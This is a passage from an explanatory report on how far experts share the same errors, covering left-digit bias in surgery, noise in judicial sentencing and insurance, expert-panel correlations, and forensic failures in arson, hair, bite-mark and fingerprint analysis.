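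Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure differed from the others. They had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for a clot, and some may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart was to blame. The similar clot rates at 30 days suggest that the note was not a sign of lower risk, although the estimate is imprecise and the true rate could be about a fifth lower. If the note did influence doctors, a second doctor who read it could be influenced in the same way. The figures are averages, so they cannot show whether any such influence is slight in most doctors or strong in a few.

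The evidence is cleaner for left-digit bias, the tendency to judge a number by its first digit, which makes $4.99 seem much lower than $5. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) compared heart-attack patients just under 80 with those who had just turned 80. All were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The patients just under 80 were about 30 per cent more likely to have bypass surgery, according to *Left-Digit Bias and CABG* (2020), a summary on CTSNet, a website for heart surgeons. Olenski and colleagues found no similar drop around other birthdays, such as the 77th or 78th.

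Patients cannot choose whether they have a heart attack just before or just after turning 80, so this comparison is less open to hidden differences between patients than the one based on nurses' notes. It does not show whether doctors operate too often on people of 79 or too seldom on people of 80, but differences in the patients' health can hardly justify so sharp a change. A patient who has just turned 80 and asks for a second opinion may see another doctor who also thinks of her as in her eighties.

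Left-digit bias in medicine also appears at younger ages. Marginal Revolution's *Left Digit Bias in Medicine* (2023) quotes an account of research by the economist Stephen Coussens, who examined more than five million patient records. Patients slightly over 40 were almost 10 per cent more likely to be tested for a heart attack than patients just under 40.

### What training adds

Left-digit bias affects shoppers as well as surgeons, so medical school cannot be its source. But training determines what the bias acts on. Doctors learn that older patients face greater risks, and they use the age of 40 as a rule of thumb for a possible heart attack. Left-digit bias then leads them to treat a gradually rising risk as if it jumped at a particular age. For bypass surgery, the jump does not come from a written rule, since the San Mateo Daily Journal reports that guidelines set no age limit for the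 operation.

Anchoring on a nurse's note depends more on what the doctor has learned. A note that mentions heart failure can persuade a doctor to stop looking for a clot because the doctor knows that heart failure causes breathlessness. Someone with no medical education would not make that connection. In the Draw-a-Person test, by contrast, untrained students made the same mistake as clinicians, whose experience had failed to correct it. Knight and Leveson traced the shared programming errors they described to a different cause, gaps in some students' knowledge.

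The distinction affects who would make a useful second judge. Someone from another profession may not have learned the idea that misled the first expert, but is likely to share the habit of treating 80 as much older than 79. For errors like the latter, changing the information experts see may help more than choosing different experts. Ly and colleagues suggest, for example, that triage notes should describe a patient's symptoms instead of naming a diagnosis.

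Errors can also spread through a profession without a shared cognitive bias, because its members learn the same methods, apply the same formulas and imitate one another.

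## How much of experts' error is shared and how much is individual

Professionals who judge the same case often reach very different answers, which suggests that much of their error is individual. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected evidence of this variation, which they call noise, in law, insurance, medicine and other fields. They argue that organisations concentrate on bias and overlook noise, though it often does as much harm.

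### Judges who disagree

Kahneman and colleagues divide noise into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, such as when one judge gives longer sentences than another overall. Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Two judges with the same average sentence may still disagree because one is harsher on fraud and the other on robbery. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, for example because of mood or fatigue.

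In a 1981 study by Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 208 US federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases, each a robbery or a fraud. All the judges chose prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the sentences that two randomly chosen judges gave the same defendant differed by an average of 3.8 years. In one fraud case the average prison term was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

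Kahneman and colleagues calculated that sentences for the same defendant had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The components add as squares (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²), so each accounts for half of the variance. The pattern noise here includes occasion noise, because each judge sentenced each defendant only once.

Kahneman and colleagues also ran a noise audit at an insurance company, in which several professionals separately judged the same cases. Underwriters set premiums and claims adjusters estimated the cost of claims. For each pair of employees who judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two figures by their average. The median was 55 per cent for underwriters and 43 per cent for claims adjusters. A difference of 55 per cent means, for example, that one underwriter sets a premium of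 $9,500 and another sets $16,700. Executives had expected about 10 per cent.

Hypothetical cases may exaggerate noise, because a written summary omits details that each reader fills in differently. But real decisions vary too. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent.

They accept that a cognitive bias, such as left-digit bias, produces a shared error when most people have it to about the same degree. But people often have a bias to different degrees, or it pulls them in different directions, which produces noise. Two doctors who both stick to their first impressions will make different mistakes if those impressions differ.

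### What an audit cannot detect

A noise audit requires no knowledge of the right answers, so it is easy to run but cannot reveal an error that everyone makes. If all 208 judges had added five years to every sentence, the differences between them would have been the same. If every underwriter had doubled every premium, the median difference would still have been 55 per cent. Kahneman and colleagues compare an audit to looking at the back of a shooting target, which shows the spread of the holes but not the bull's-eye.

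Suppose emergency doctors guess patients' weights, each with a bias of 5 kilograms and errors with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, so that each doctor's mean squared error is 125. If their errors correlate at 0.2, the part that varies between doctors judging the same patient is 80, and the part they share is 45. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the individual part is 20 and the shared part is 105. An auditor who saw only the guesses would find noise of 8.9 kilograms in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The second group would look better, although its doctors are no more accurate individually and would gain much less from pooling their guesses.

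Kahneman and colleagues reply that reducing noise is worthwhile however large the bias is. Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and squared noise, so the gain in accuracy from reducing noise doesn't depend on the size of the bias. This is a good reason to reduce noise, but it doesn't show that noise is the larger part of the error.

Shared error is also hard to measure in sentencing, because researchers can't look up the correct sentence for a robbery. They can show that judges differ, but they need a moral standard to say that all of them are too harsh. To compare shared with individual error, researchers need tasks with known answers.

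### Panels whose answers researchers could check

Engineers and government agencies sometimes ask panels of experts to estimate quantities for which data are scarce, such as the chance that a dam will fail. Researchers test the experts by adding questions from the same field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. Delft University of Technology, in the Netherlands, keeps a database of such studies, on subjects including space debris, volcanic eruptions and falls from ladders.

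Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, tested every study in the database for two kinds of correlated error. Errors are correlated within an expert when, for example, someone who overestimates one quantity tends to overestimate the others, and between experts when different people tend to miss the same quantity in the same direction. Wilson found correlation between experts in more studies than correlation within experts.

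This result counts against the idea that experts differ mainly because each tends to guess high or low, since that tendency, called level noise, would cause each expert's errors to correlate with one another. Wilson's comparison is less informative about pattern and occasion noise, which need not produce either kind of correlation. It also concerns how often correlations occurred, not how strong they were. Cooke's more recent analysis of expert panels found only modest dependence between the errors in experts' central estimates.

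The studies are also small. About half of the 45 panels in the database answered ten or fewer test questions. With ten questions, an observed correlation of 0.2 between two experts' errors is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.7, so a researcher could easily find no significant correlation between two experts who share a good deal of error. Combining many pairs of experts reduces the uncertainty, but by less than it would if the pairs were independent, because all the pairs in a panel answer the same few questions.

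Most mathematical methods for combining experts' estimates assume that the experts are independent. In the studies where Wilson found correlation between experts, models that allowed for it forecast better than models that did not. One reason is that assuming independence makes a panel's average look more precise than it is. If five unbiased experts' errors correlate at 0.5, the typical error of their average is 0.77 times that of one expert, but an analyst who assumes independence will calculate 0.45. The analyst's range of plausible values will be a little over half as wide as it should be.

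### Errors on opposite sides of the truth

A simpler measure of shared error is the bracketing rate, the share of pairs of judges whose errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. If a patient weighs 80 kilograms and two doctors guess 77 and 85, they are wrong by 4 kilograms on average, but the average of their guesses is wrong by 1 kilogram. If they guess 85 and 89, they are wrong by 7 kilograms on average, and so is the average of their guesses. When judges are scored by the size of their errors, averaging two estimates helps only when the estimates bracket the truth.

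*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* describes a survey in which 96 adults considered five forecasters, whose errors in predicting attendance at a film series averaged 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how large the error would be for the average of the five forecasts, 67 of them answered 30. That is correct only if all five forecasters always err in the same direction.

Shared bias and correlated errors both lower the bracketing rate. If two judges are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated and follow a bell curve, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth half the time. The rate falls to 44 per cent if their errors correlate at 0.2, to 33 per cent at 0.5 and to 20 per cent at 0.8. If their errors are uncorrelated but they share a bias as large as the standard deviation of their errors, the rate is 27 per cent. A constant bias therefore affects the bracketing rate but not the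 error correlation. The bracketing rate does not reflect the size of errors, so two narrow misses on opposite sides of the truth count the same as two wide ones.

The gain from averaging gives an indirect measure of bracketing in larger groups. For each question or forecasting period, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* divides the error of a group's average estimate by the average error of its members, and averages these ratios. In 40 laboratory data sets, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, the group average was 37 per cent more accurate than the average member. For professional economists' forecasts of six US economic indicators, the gain was 21 per cent.

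If the errors follow a bell curve, a gain of 37 per cent in a large group, meaning an average ratio of 0.63 between the group's error and a typical member's, implies that about half of a typical member's mean squared error is shared. A gain of 21 per cent, or an average ratio of 0.79, implies that about four-fifths is shared. Squaring the ratios would understate these shares, at 40 and 62 per cent, because each ratio is an average across questions. Such an average comes out lower than a single ratio of overall errors, since questions on which the group's error happens to be tiny count as much as the rest. With error correlations of 0.5 and 0.8, two people would err on opposite sides of the truth about a third of the time in the laboratory tasks and about a fifth of the time among the economists. These calculations are rough, because real errors need not follow a bell curve and some periods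 are harder to forecast than others.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports an experiment in which people answered 40 numerical questions, some by intuition and others by analysis. Averaging even two people's estimates improved accuracy, but adding people beyond 20 made very little difference. If their errors had been unbiased and unrelated, increasing the group from 20 to 80 would have halved the error. Most of the error that remained at 20 must therefore have been shared.

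### The range of 0.1 to 0.3

Spiro compares the correlated errors of AI models with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At a correlation of 0.1, even a very large crowd is equivalent to at most 10 independent opinions, and at 0.3, to at most about 3.3. Spiro did not measure the human correlation. The study's human data are the Metaculus community's combined forecasts, which don't show how closely individual forecasters' errors are correlated.

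Spiro attributes the range to a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, but gives no page number. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, apparently an early version of that paper, reports a different quantity in its main analysis of the laboratory and economic data: how accurate the group average is compared with single judges and smaller groups. It does not report the range there. The range is therefore unconfirmed and only weakly supports a claim about how human experts err.

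The measured gains from averaging, 37 and 21 per cent, are also smaller than would be expected if errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. With correlations in that range, the average forecast of a large group of unbiased forecasters would be about a half to two-thirds more accurate than a typical member's. A bias common to the whole group could explain the difference, because the correlation leaves out constant bias. But a group with such a bias shares more error than the correlation suggests.

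### Why no single figure describes experts

The table below combines these results with two from earlier sections. The last column shows whether the researchers had a correct answer to compare the experts' answers with. Without one, they cannot tell shared errors from shared knowledge.

| Task and judges | What the figure describes | Value | Correct answers known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing hypothetical defendants, 208 US federal judges (Clancy and colleagues) | Average difference between two judges' sentences | 3.8 years, where the average sentence was 7.0 | No |
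| Setting insurance premiums (Kahneman and colleagues) | Median difference between two underwriters, relative to their average | 55% | No |
| Estimating insurance claims (Kahneman and colleagues) | The same, for two claims adjusters | 43% | No |
| Medical judgments (cited by Broomell and Budescu) | Correlation between judgments, not errors | 0.76 to 0.79 | Not used |
| Programming a missile-launch decision, 27 students (Knight and Leveson) | Inputs on which at least two programs failed, out of a million | 1,255, against about 127 if independent | Yes, from a reference program |
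| Expert panels in the Delft database (Wilson) | Which kind of error correlation was more common | Between experts, rather than within one expert | Yes |
| Laboratory estimates, nearly 1,400 people (*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*) | Gain in accuracy of the group average over the average member | 37% | Yes |
| Economic forecasts, professional economists (*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*) | The same | 21% | Yes |
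| Forecasting crowds (Spiro, citing Mannes and colleagues) | Correlation between errors | 0.1 to 0.3, unconfirmed | Yes |

Most of these figures cannot be converted into one another, so the smallest and largest are not the ends of a single range. The sentencing data give only the individual part of the judges' variation, but an error correlation also depends on the shared part. The medical correlations combine shared error with the shared ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Constant bias affects the gains from averaging but not a correlation.

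Even with one measure for every task, the results would depend on where the judges got their information. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) compares two earlier experiments in which people estimated probabilities. In the first, the judges were more likely to draw on different knowledge. Increasing the number of judges from 1 to 21 made their average estimate steadily better at telling true statements from false ones. In the second, the judges were more likely to rely on the same information about frequencies. Averaging up to 60 of them brought the estimates closer to how often events happened, but did little to help separate the events that would happen from those that would not.

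Ariely and colleagues also predicted that the average of two people's estimates would be more informative than the average of one person's estimates on two occasions, and their results broadly supported this. Averaging one person's answers can cancel some occasion noise, but the person brings the same knowledge both times. A hospital is therefore likely to gain less from asking the same doctor to look at a scan again next week than from asking a colleague, unless the colleague has learned the same things from the same sources.

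The bias that experts share also varies with the kind of work. Ariely and colleagues report that people who estimate probabilities are usually overconfident, but that US National Weather Service forecasters' estimates of the chance of rain are close to how often it rains. People are generally overconfident on sets of questions where they get fewer than about 75 per cent right, and underconfident on easier sets. Some researchers attribute much of this overconfidence to experimenters often choosing unusually tricky questions.

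## Forensic methods that whole disciplines taught without testing

Forensic examiners, who compare hairs, read burn marks or match fingerprints for the police and the courts, seldom learn whether they were right. The case closes with a jury's verdict, which often relies on the examiner's own testimony. An examiner can therefore use an unsound method for a whole career, and teach it to others, without any case exposing it. American weather forecasters, by contrast, learn the next day whether it rained, which is probably part of the reason they estimate the chance of rain well.

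### How an untested method spreads

Many forensic specialities developed in police departments and crime laboratories, where newcomers learned by working beside someone experienced. *The Mythology of Arson Investigation* (Lentini, 2007) contrasts fire investigators who learned this way with DNA analysts, whose leading figures trained as scientists and would ask for data before accepting a claim. Lentini, himself a fire investigator, thinks most of the false beliefs in his field began as honest generalizations. An investigator who saw broken concrete around the remains of a petrol can might infer petrol the next time he saw broken concrete. His apprentices would learn the inference as fact and reach the same conclusions he did, and their agreement would seem to confirm it.

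Certification gives little protection against a faulty method when the certifying board consists of people who practise it. The board can check that candidates apply the method as its members do, but if the method is wrong, candidates pass by making the same mistake as the board.

Courts reinforced the pattern. Under a rule from a 1923 case, *Frye v. United States*, many American judges admitted a scientific technique once the relevant field generally accepted it. When that field consisted of the technique's own practitioners, judges were treating the practitioners' agreement as a sign that the technique worked. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeal court allowed testimony from dentists who matched a defendant's teeth to a bite, although it acknowledged that no established science of bite-mark identification existed. Other courts then cited *Marx* when they admitted bite-mark evidence.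 In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether a technique had been tested and how often it went wrong, but many older techniques stayed in use.

### The signs of arson

Fire investigators try to establish where a fire started and then what started it. For decades they were taught that certain marks showed the use of an accelerant, a liquid such as petrol that makes a fire spread quickly. According to *Fire Pattern Analysis and Case Study Review in Post-Flashover Fires* (2012), investigators before 1992 widely believed that only an ignitable liquid could create some of these marks. The table lists the main signs Lentini discusses. Several also appear in accidental fires after flashover, when nearly everything in a room catches fire.

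| Sign | What investigators learned | What can produce it without arson |
|---|---|---|
| Crazed glass, a web of fine cracks in a window | Rapid heating, perhaps from an accelerant | Water from firefighters' hoses on hot glass |
| Spalled concrete, with pieces broken from the surface | Petrol burning on the floor | Heat from the building's ordinary contents |
| Pour patterns, irregular burns with sharp edges on a floor | Someone poured a liquid there | Heat from burning gases above, or fallen plasterboard that shields part of the floor |
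| Large, shiny blisters on charred wood | A fast fire, probably with an accelerant | Many kinds of fire |
| Burning under furniture, or holes in the floor | A fire that started at floor level with a liquid | Flashover |

Most of these signs seemed plausible because investigators believed that petrol burns hotter than wood. Petrol releases heat faster, but Lentini reports no measurable difference in temperature between fires with and without an accelerant.

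At first a fire burns mainly where its fuel is. Smoke and hot gas collect under the ceiling, and this layer radiates heat onto everything below as it heats up. At flashover, when the layer reaches about 600°C, the heat ignites the furniture and the floor, including areas the original flames never reached. Investigators who believed that fire burns downwards only with the help of a liquid would see the scorched floor as evidence of arson. A fast fire is not good evidence of arson either, because a burning sofa can bring a room to flashover in less than five minutes.

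Glass crazes when it cools quickly, not when it heats quickly. After a 1991 wildfire in Oakland, California, Lentini and his colleagues found crazing only where firefighters had been at work. In later laboratory experiments, they produced it by cooling hot glass quickly, but never by heating glass quickly. The experiments were simple, and Lentini remarks that nobody had bothered to do them before.

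The belief had spread through print as well as apprenticeship. A 1977 survey for the US Law Enforcement Assistance Administration listed the signs with a warning that they had received little or no scientific testing. In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, published a handbook that repeated most of them without the warning. Textbook writers cited the handbook or one another, so an investigator who checked several textbooks would find the same untested claim apparently confirmed in each.

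In Britain, the most widely read textbook on fire investigation, published in 1985, correctly attributed the cracks to cooling by water, and the crazed-glass belief never caught on. British and American investigators saw the same kind of glass in the same kind of fires. Two countries are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that American investigators shared the error because of what they had read, not because of what they saw at fires.

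In 1992 the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body, published NFPA 921, a guide that warned against several of the signs. Many investigators protested. Lentini writes that accepting the guide would have required them to admit that their profession had mistaken hundreds or thousands of accidental fires for arson. In 1998 the committee responded to complaints by removing the word "misconception" from the guide's section titles, but it kept the warnings.

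People went to prison because investigators relied on these mistaken signs. In 1989 Han Tak Lee's daughter died in a fire in Pennsylvania. An investigator calculated that the building's timbers should have taken four and a half hours to burn through, but the fire had lasted 28 minutes, so he concluded that someone had used an accelerant. He assumed that wood burns at a fixed rate of an inch in 45 minutes, and from one side only. Lentini points out that even at that rate, a board an inch and a half thick would burn through in 34 minutes if both sides were alight. Lee spent about 24 years in prison before a court overturned his conviction. In 2004 Texas executed Cameron Todd Willingham for a house fire that had killed his three children. Lentini quotes a Texas fire marshal who said of investigators' past statements in court, "They were true then, but they aren't now."

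### Fifty-three investigators and two burned rooms

Carman's *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* describes a test that specialists from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) gave 53 fire investigators at a training seminar in Las Vegas in 2005. The instructors built two nearly identical furnished rooms, each with one open doorway, and lit a fire in a different place in each. They let both rooms burn for seven minutes, including at least two minutes after flashover. The investigators, who had not seen the fires, then looked around each room and wrote down which quarter of it the fire had started in.

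Three of the 53 were right about the first room, and three about the second. If everyone had guessed blindly, about 13 would have been right each time, and the chance of three or fewer being right in one room would have been about 1 in 4,000.

The score was so low that many of the investigators must have responded to something that pointed away from the origin. If they had learned nothing from the marks and guessed, each would have had one chance in four of choosing the right quarter of the room, and about 13 would have been correct. The result would have been similar if each had misread the room in a different way, because their answers would have scattered over all four quarters.

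Because the 50 wrong answers were spread over only three quarters, at least 17 investigators must have chosen the same wrong quarter. Two investigators picked at random would therefore give the same wrong answer at least 28 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent if everyone had guessed. Carman does not say how the wrong answers were divided, so the true figure could be much higher.

The cause was probably the flow of air. Before flashover, the worst damage is usually near the burning object. Afterwards, the room fills with unburned gas and most of the room has almost no oxygen, so flames survive mainly where fresh air comes in. In both rooms, air flowed through the doorway to the opposite wall and burned it severely, although the fires had started elsewhere. Investigators had learned to look for the lowest burning and the deepest char, and those who got such exercises wrong typically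 said that post-flashover damage had misled them.

The three who were right about the first room were not the same three who were right about the second, so the exercise did not identify a skilled minority the others should have followed. Any vote would have picked a wrong quarter in both rooms, because voting fails when a case misleads most of the voters.

The test was harsh, because participants had only a brief look, could not move debris, and had no witnesses to interview. In the second room, even the ATF specialists who knew where the fire had started said they could not have found the origin from the burn marks alone. But in the first room, a mark from the early fire survived next to the bed because little fresh air reached that corner, yet only three people chose correctly. Carman adds that 8 to 10 per cent of students got a similar exercise right at a federal training centre in Georgia,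 where experienced investigators had been taking the same course since the early 1990s. The centre kept no records, so that figure relies on instructors' memories.

Some researchers have more confidence in burn marks. Hopkins, Gorbett and Kennedy burned full-scale rooms for their 2007 paper *Fire Pattern Persistence and Predictability* and concluded that early patterns survive flashover and can help locate the origin when investigators use them properly. Carman accepts that this happened in their tests but doubts that it holds for every arrangement of doors and windows. When Gorbett and Tinsley set out to measure investigators' accuracy in *Fire Investigation Origin Determination Survey*, they noted a lack of earlier studies and listed only Carman's exercise.

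### Hair, bullets and bites

Before DNA testing became routine, examiners at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects. A clear difference can rule a suspect out, but a resemblance is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many other people's hair would look the same. *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons* (Houck and Budowle, 2002) reports DNA checks of 80 comparisons in which examiners had judged the hairs to look alike. In nine, the hairs came from different people.

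After several exonerations, the FBI agreed to review its hair examiners' past testimony with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). By April 2015, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*, the reviewers had found erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials (96 per cent) in which hair evidence counted against the defendant. They found errors in 33 of the 35 trials that had led to a death sentence, and nine of those defendants had already been executed. According to the joint announcement, NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), 26 of 28 examiners gave erroneous testimony or submitted erroneous laboratory reports.

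Wisconsin Watch (2017) lists three kinds of error by hair examiners. Some examiners claimed or implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Some gave odds that they had no data to support. Others cited the number of hairs they had compared over the years as evidence that a match was reliable, but experience isn't evidence of accuracy unless someone checks the answers.

These errors were exaggerations, so a hair in one of these cases may still have come from the defendant. The reviewers looked only at incriminating testimony, so they could not tell whether examiners also exaggerated evidence that helped the defence. The review did establish that nearly everybody in the unit overstated the evidence, so an audit that only compared examiners with one another might have found little wrong. The practice also spread beyond the unit, since according to EJI's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic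 Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015), FBI examiners trained between 500 and 1,000 state and local analysts in the same techniques.

In bullet-lead analysis, FBI chemists measured traces of other elements, such as antimony and arsenic, in a bullet from a crime scene and in bullets that belonged to a suspect. If the amounts were indistinguishable, the chemists might tell a jury that the bullets came from the same box or batch. The measurements were accurate, but the inference required knowing how many other bullets had the same composition. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council estimated that one uniform batch of lead could yield between 12,000 and 35 million small-calibre bullets. The FBI gave up the method in September 2005, after using it in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s. Prosecutors had introduced the results at trial in fewer than a fifth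 of those cases. The FBI said that it still supported the method's scientific basis and attributed the decision to the method's cost and limited value as evidence.

Bite-mark examiners often disagree with one another. In a 2015 study by the dentists Freeman and Pretty, nearly 40 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. In only four cases did they all agree on whether the photograph gave enough evidence to judge if the mark was a human bite.

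Forensic dentists can disagree about a photograph and still share the mistaken belief that a bite mark can identify someone. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023), a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found no adequate support for any of the field's three main assumptions: that each person's front teeth are unique, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that examiners can reliably read it. Even when examiners agree, their agreement can be worthless as evidence. In 1985, two forensic dentists told a Wisconsin jury that Robert Lee Stinson's teeth matched bite marks on a murder victim. He spent 23 years in prison, and DNA evidence later pointed to another man.

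### A diagnosis that doctors taught one another

Medical examiners, the doctors who certify causes of sudden or violent death, can share a mistaken diagnosis in the same way. "Excited delirium" was supposed to be a potentially fatal state of extreme agitation, with unusual strength and little sensitivity to pain. The Baltimore Banner traces the term to a review of deaths in police custody in Florida in the mid-1980s. No autopsy finding or laboratory test can confirm the condition, so a doctor who diagnosed it relied heavily on descriptions of the person's behavior, often from the officers who had restrained that person.

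Charles Wetli, a pathologist who had helped to introduce the diagnosis of excited delirium, attributed the deaths of a series of Black women in Miami to cocaine and sexual activity. His superior later re-examined the cases and concluded that someone had killed the women, and police came to suspect a serial murderer. The diagnosis still spread, and in 2009 the American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed it in a paper.

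The American Psychiatric Association criticized the term "excited delirium" in 2020, and the American Medical Association opposed its use as a diagnosis in 2021. The National Association of Medical Examiners stopped endorsing it in 2023, and the American College of Emergency Physicians withdrew its 2009 paper supporting the diagnosis the same year.

An audit in Maryland suggests how much the diagnosis of excited delirium, together with other practices, could affect one office's rulings. After the state's former chief medical examiner, David Fowler, testified that George Floyd's death at the hands of a Minneapolis police officer should count as "undetermined", more than 450 medical experts called for a review of his office's work. The state then hired 12 outside forensic pathologists to examine 87 deaths during or after restraint between 2003 and 2019. Three of them, chosen at random, reviewed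 each case, at first without knowing the dead person's race or the office's conclusion. Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Audit Identifies Significant Misclassifications of Deaths* (2025) reports that the reviewers disagreed with the office in 44 cases. All three would have ruled the death a homicide in 36 cases that the office had classified otherwise, as would two of the three in five more. The office had cited excited delirium in nearly half the cases reviewed.

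In 41 of the 44 disputed cases, the reviewers favoured homicide where the office had recorded 34 deaths as undetermined, five as accidents and two as natural. If the doctors had made scattered, individual mistakes, some should have gone each way. The auditors had already raised the concern, in an interim report in 2022, that the office systematically recorded such deaths as undetermined. An office's examiners work under one chief and one set of policies, so one senior doctor's opinion can decide many cases over many years.

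The outside reviewers had similar training, so they could share errors, and their unanimous view is not proof. Part of the dispute may concern definitions. A medical examiner's ruling of homicide means that another person's deliberate act led to the death, whether or not that person meant to kill or broke the law. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General reported in 2026 that the medical examiner's office had not changed any of the 41 rulings. Prosecutors have also declined to reopen some of the cases, including one described in The Daily Record's *MD AG releasing findings on police-restraint deaths under medical examiner* (2026), but they were deciding whether they could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, not how someone died.

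### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners once made the boldest claims in forensic science. Some called their method "infallible" or said it had a "zero error rate" in experienced hands, as *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* recounts. When researchers later tested examiners on prints whose sources the researchers knew, the examiners did much better than analysts of bite marks or burned rooms had.

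The Mayfield case gave the strongest reason to doubt the old claims. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent the FBI an image. A computer search of the FBI's database produced 20 candidates, among them Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match, and a second examiner and a supervisor checked it and agreed. The Spanish police reported in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its finding and arrested Mayfield in May. The court appointed a fourth examiner, who also called it a match. That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

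The US Justice Department's inspector general published a report on its investigation in 2006. The two men's prints were unusually alike, as one might expect when a computer picks the closest candidates from tens of millions of people. After finding some real similarities, the examiners went back to the blurred print and began to see details in it that they had already seen in Mayfield's. The colleagues who checked the match also knew that someone had already made it. The four opinions were therefore worth much less than four independent ones.

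Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, showed that what examiners know about a case can change their conclusions. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said that these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Four of the five changed their minds, three of them to a definite non-match. With only five participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

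The case also led to a large study of examiners' accuracy. According to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, an FBI committee recommended the study, and the FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published it in 2011. It was a "black-box" study, which measured how often examiners were right without asking how they reached their conclusions. Each of the 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. They declared a false match in 0.1 per cent of comparisons where the prints came from different people, and wrongly excluded the person in 7.5 per cent of comparisons where the prints came from the same person.

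Five examiners made six false matches, and no two examiners made the same one. About 23 examiners received each pair, so the others had about 130 opportunities to repeat one of the six errors. Since none did, the chance that a second examiner would repeat such an error is probably no more than about 3 per cent. If that held in practice, a second examiner who did not know the first one's conclusion would catch nearly all false matches of this kind.

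Wrongful exclusions overlapped more between examiners than false matches did, though a second examiner would have caught most of them. In a follow-up study, examiners who saw some of the same pairs again months later repeated 30 per cent of their own wrongful exclusions and none of their four false matches. Disagreements clustered on particular pairs, as they would if some pairs are harder for nearly everyone. The examiners also erred in the same direction. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*, which covers later research, describes a general preference for avoiding false matches, even if this means more wrongful exclusions. In one palm-print study it reports, 226 examiners had a false-match rate of 0.7 per cent and a wrongful-exclusion rate of 9.5 per cent.

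Newer studies have focused on the kind of comparison that misled the FBI. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, describe one in which 156 examiners each received 100 pairs of prints. The researchers found the comparison prints by searching the FBI's current database. Examiners declared a false match in 0.2 per cent of pairs from different people. One participant made most of these errors, which suggests one examiner's poor judgment more than an error shared across the profession.

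Koehler and Liu (2021), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-matches*, studied a compulsory proficiency test that 125 fingerprint agencies had taken. The test included two pairs of very similar prints from different people. False matches made up 15.9 per cent of the answers on one pair and 28.1 per cent on the other. At the higher rate, two examiners working independently would both declare the same false match about 8 per cent of the time, and the second would catch only 72 per cent of the first one's errors. Two pairs are too few to show how often such prints turn up in casework, but searches should find them more often as databases grow, and independent checking helps least with prints this similar.

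### The reviews of 2009 and 2016

In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed American forensic science. It concluded that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, nobody had rigorously shown that any method could consistently link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. It called for research into error rates and bias and for an independent federal agency to oversee the field, but Congress never created the agency.

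Within days, the president of the International Association for Identification, the main professional body for fingerprint examiners, partly conceded the criticism by advising members not to tell courts that the method was infallible. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* notes that research on fingerprints then increased considerably.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists who advised the White House, set a more specific standard in 2016. It said that methods that depend on an examiner's judgment can be validated only by tests with known answers, which more than one research group should carry out. Experience and agreement among colleagues were not substitutes. The council found fingerprint comparison valid by this standard but said its error rate was probably higher than jurors expected. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the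 rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the 2011 study, and 1 in 18 based on a study by a Florida police laboratory. The council found that bite-mark analysis fell far short of the standard. Firearms analysis, in which examiners match a bullet or cartridge case to a gun, also fell short, because the council knew of only one suitable study.

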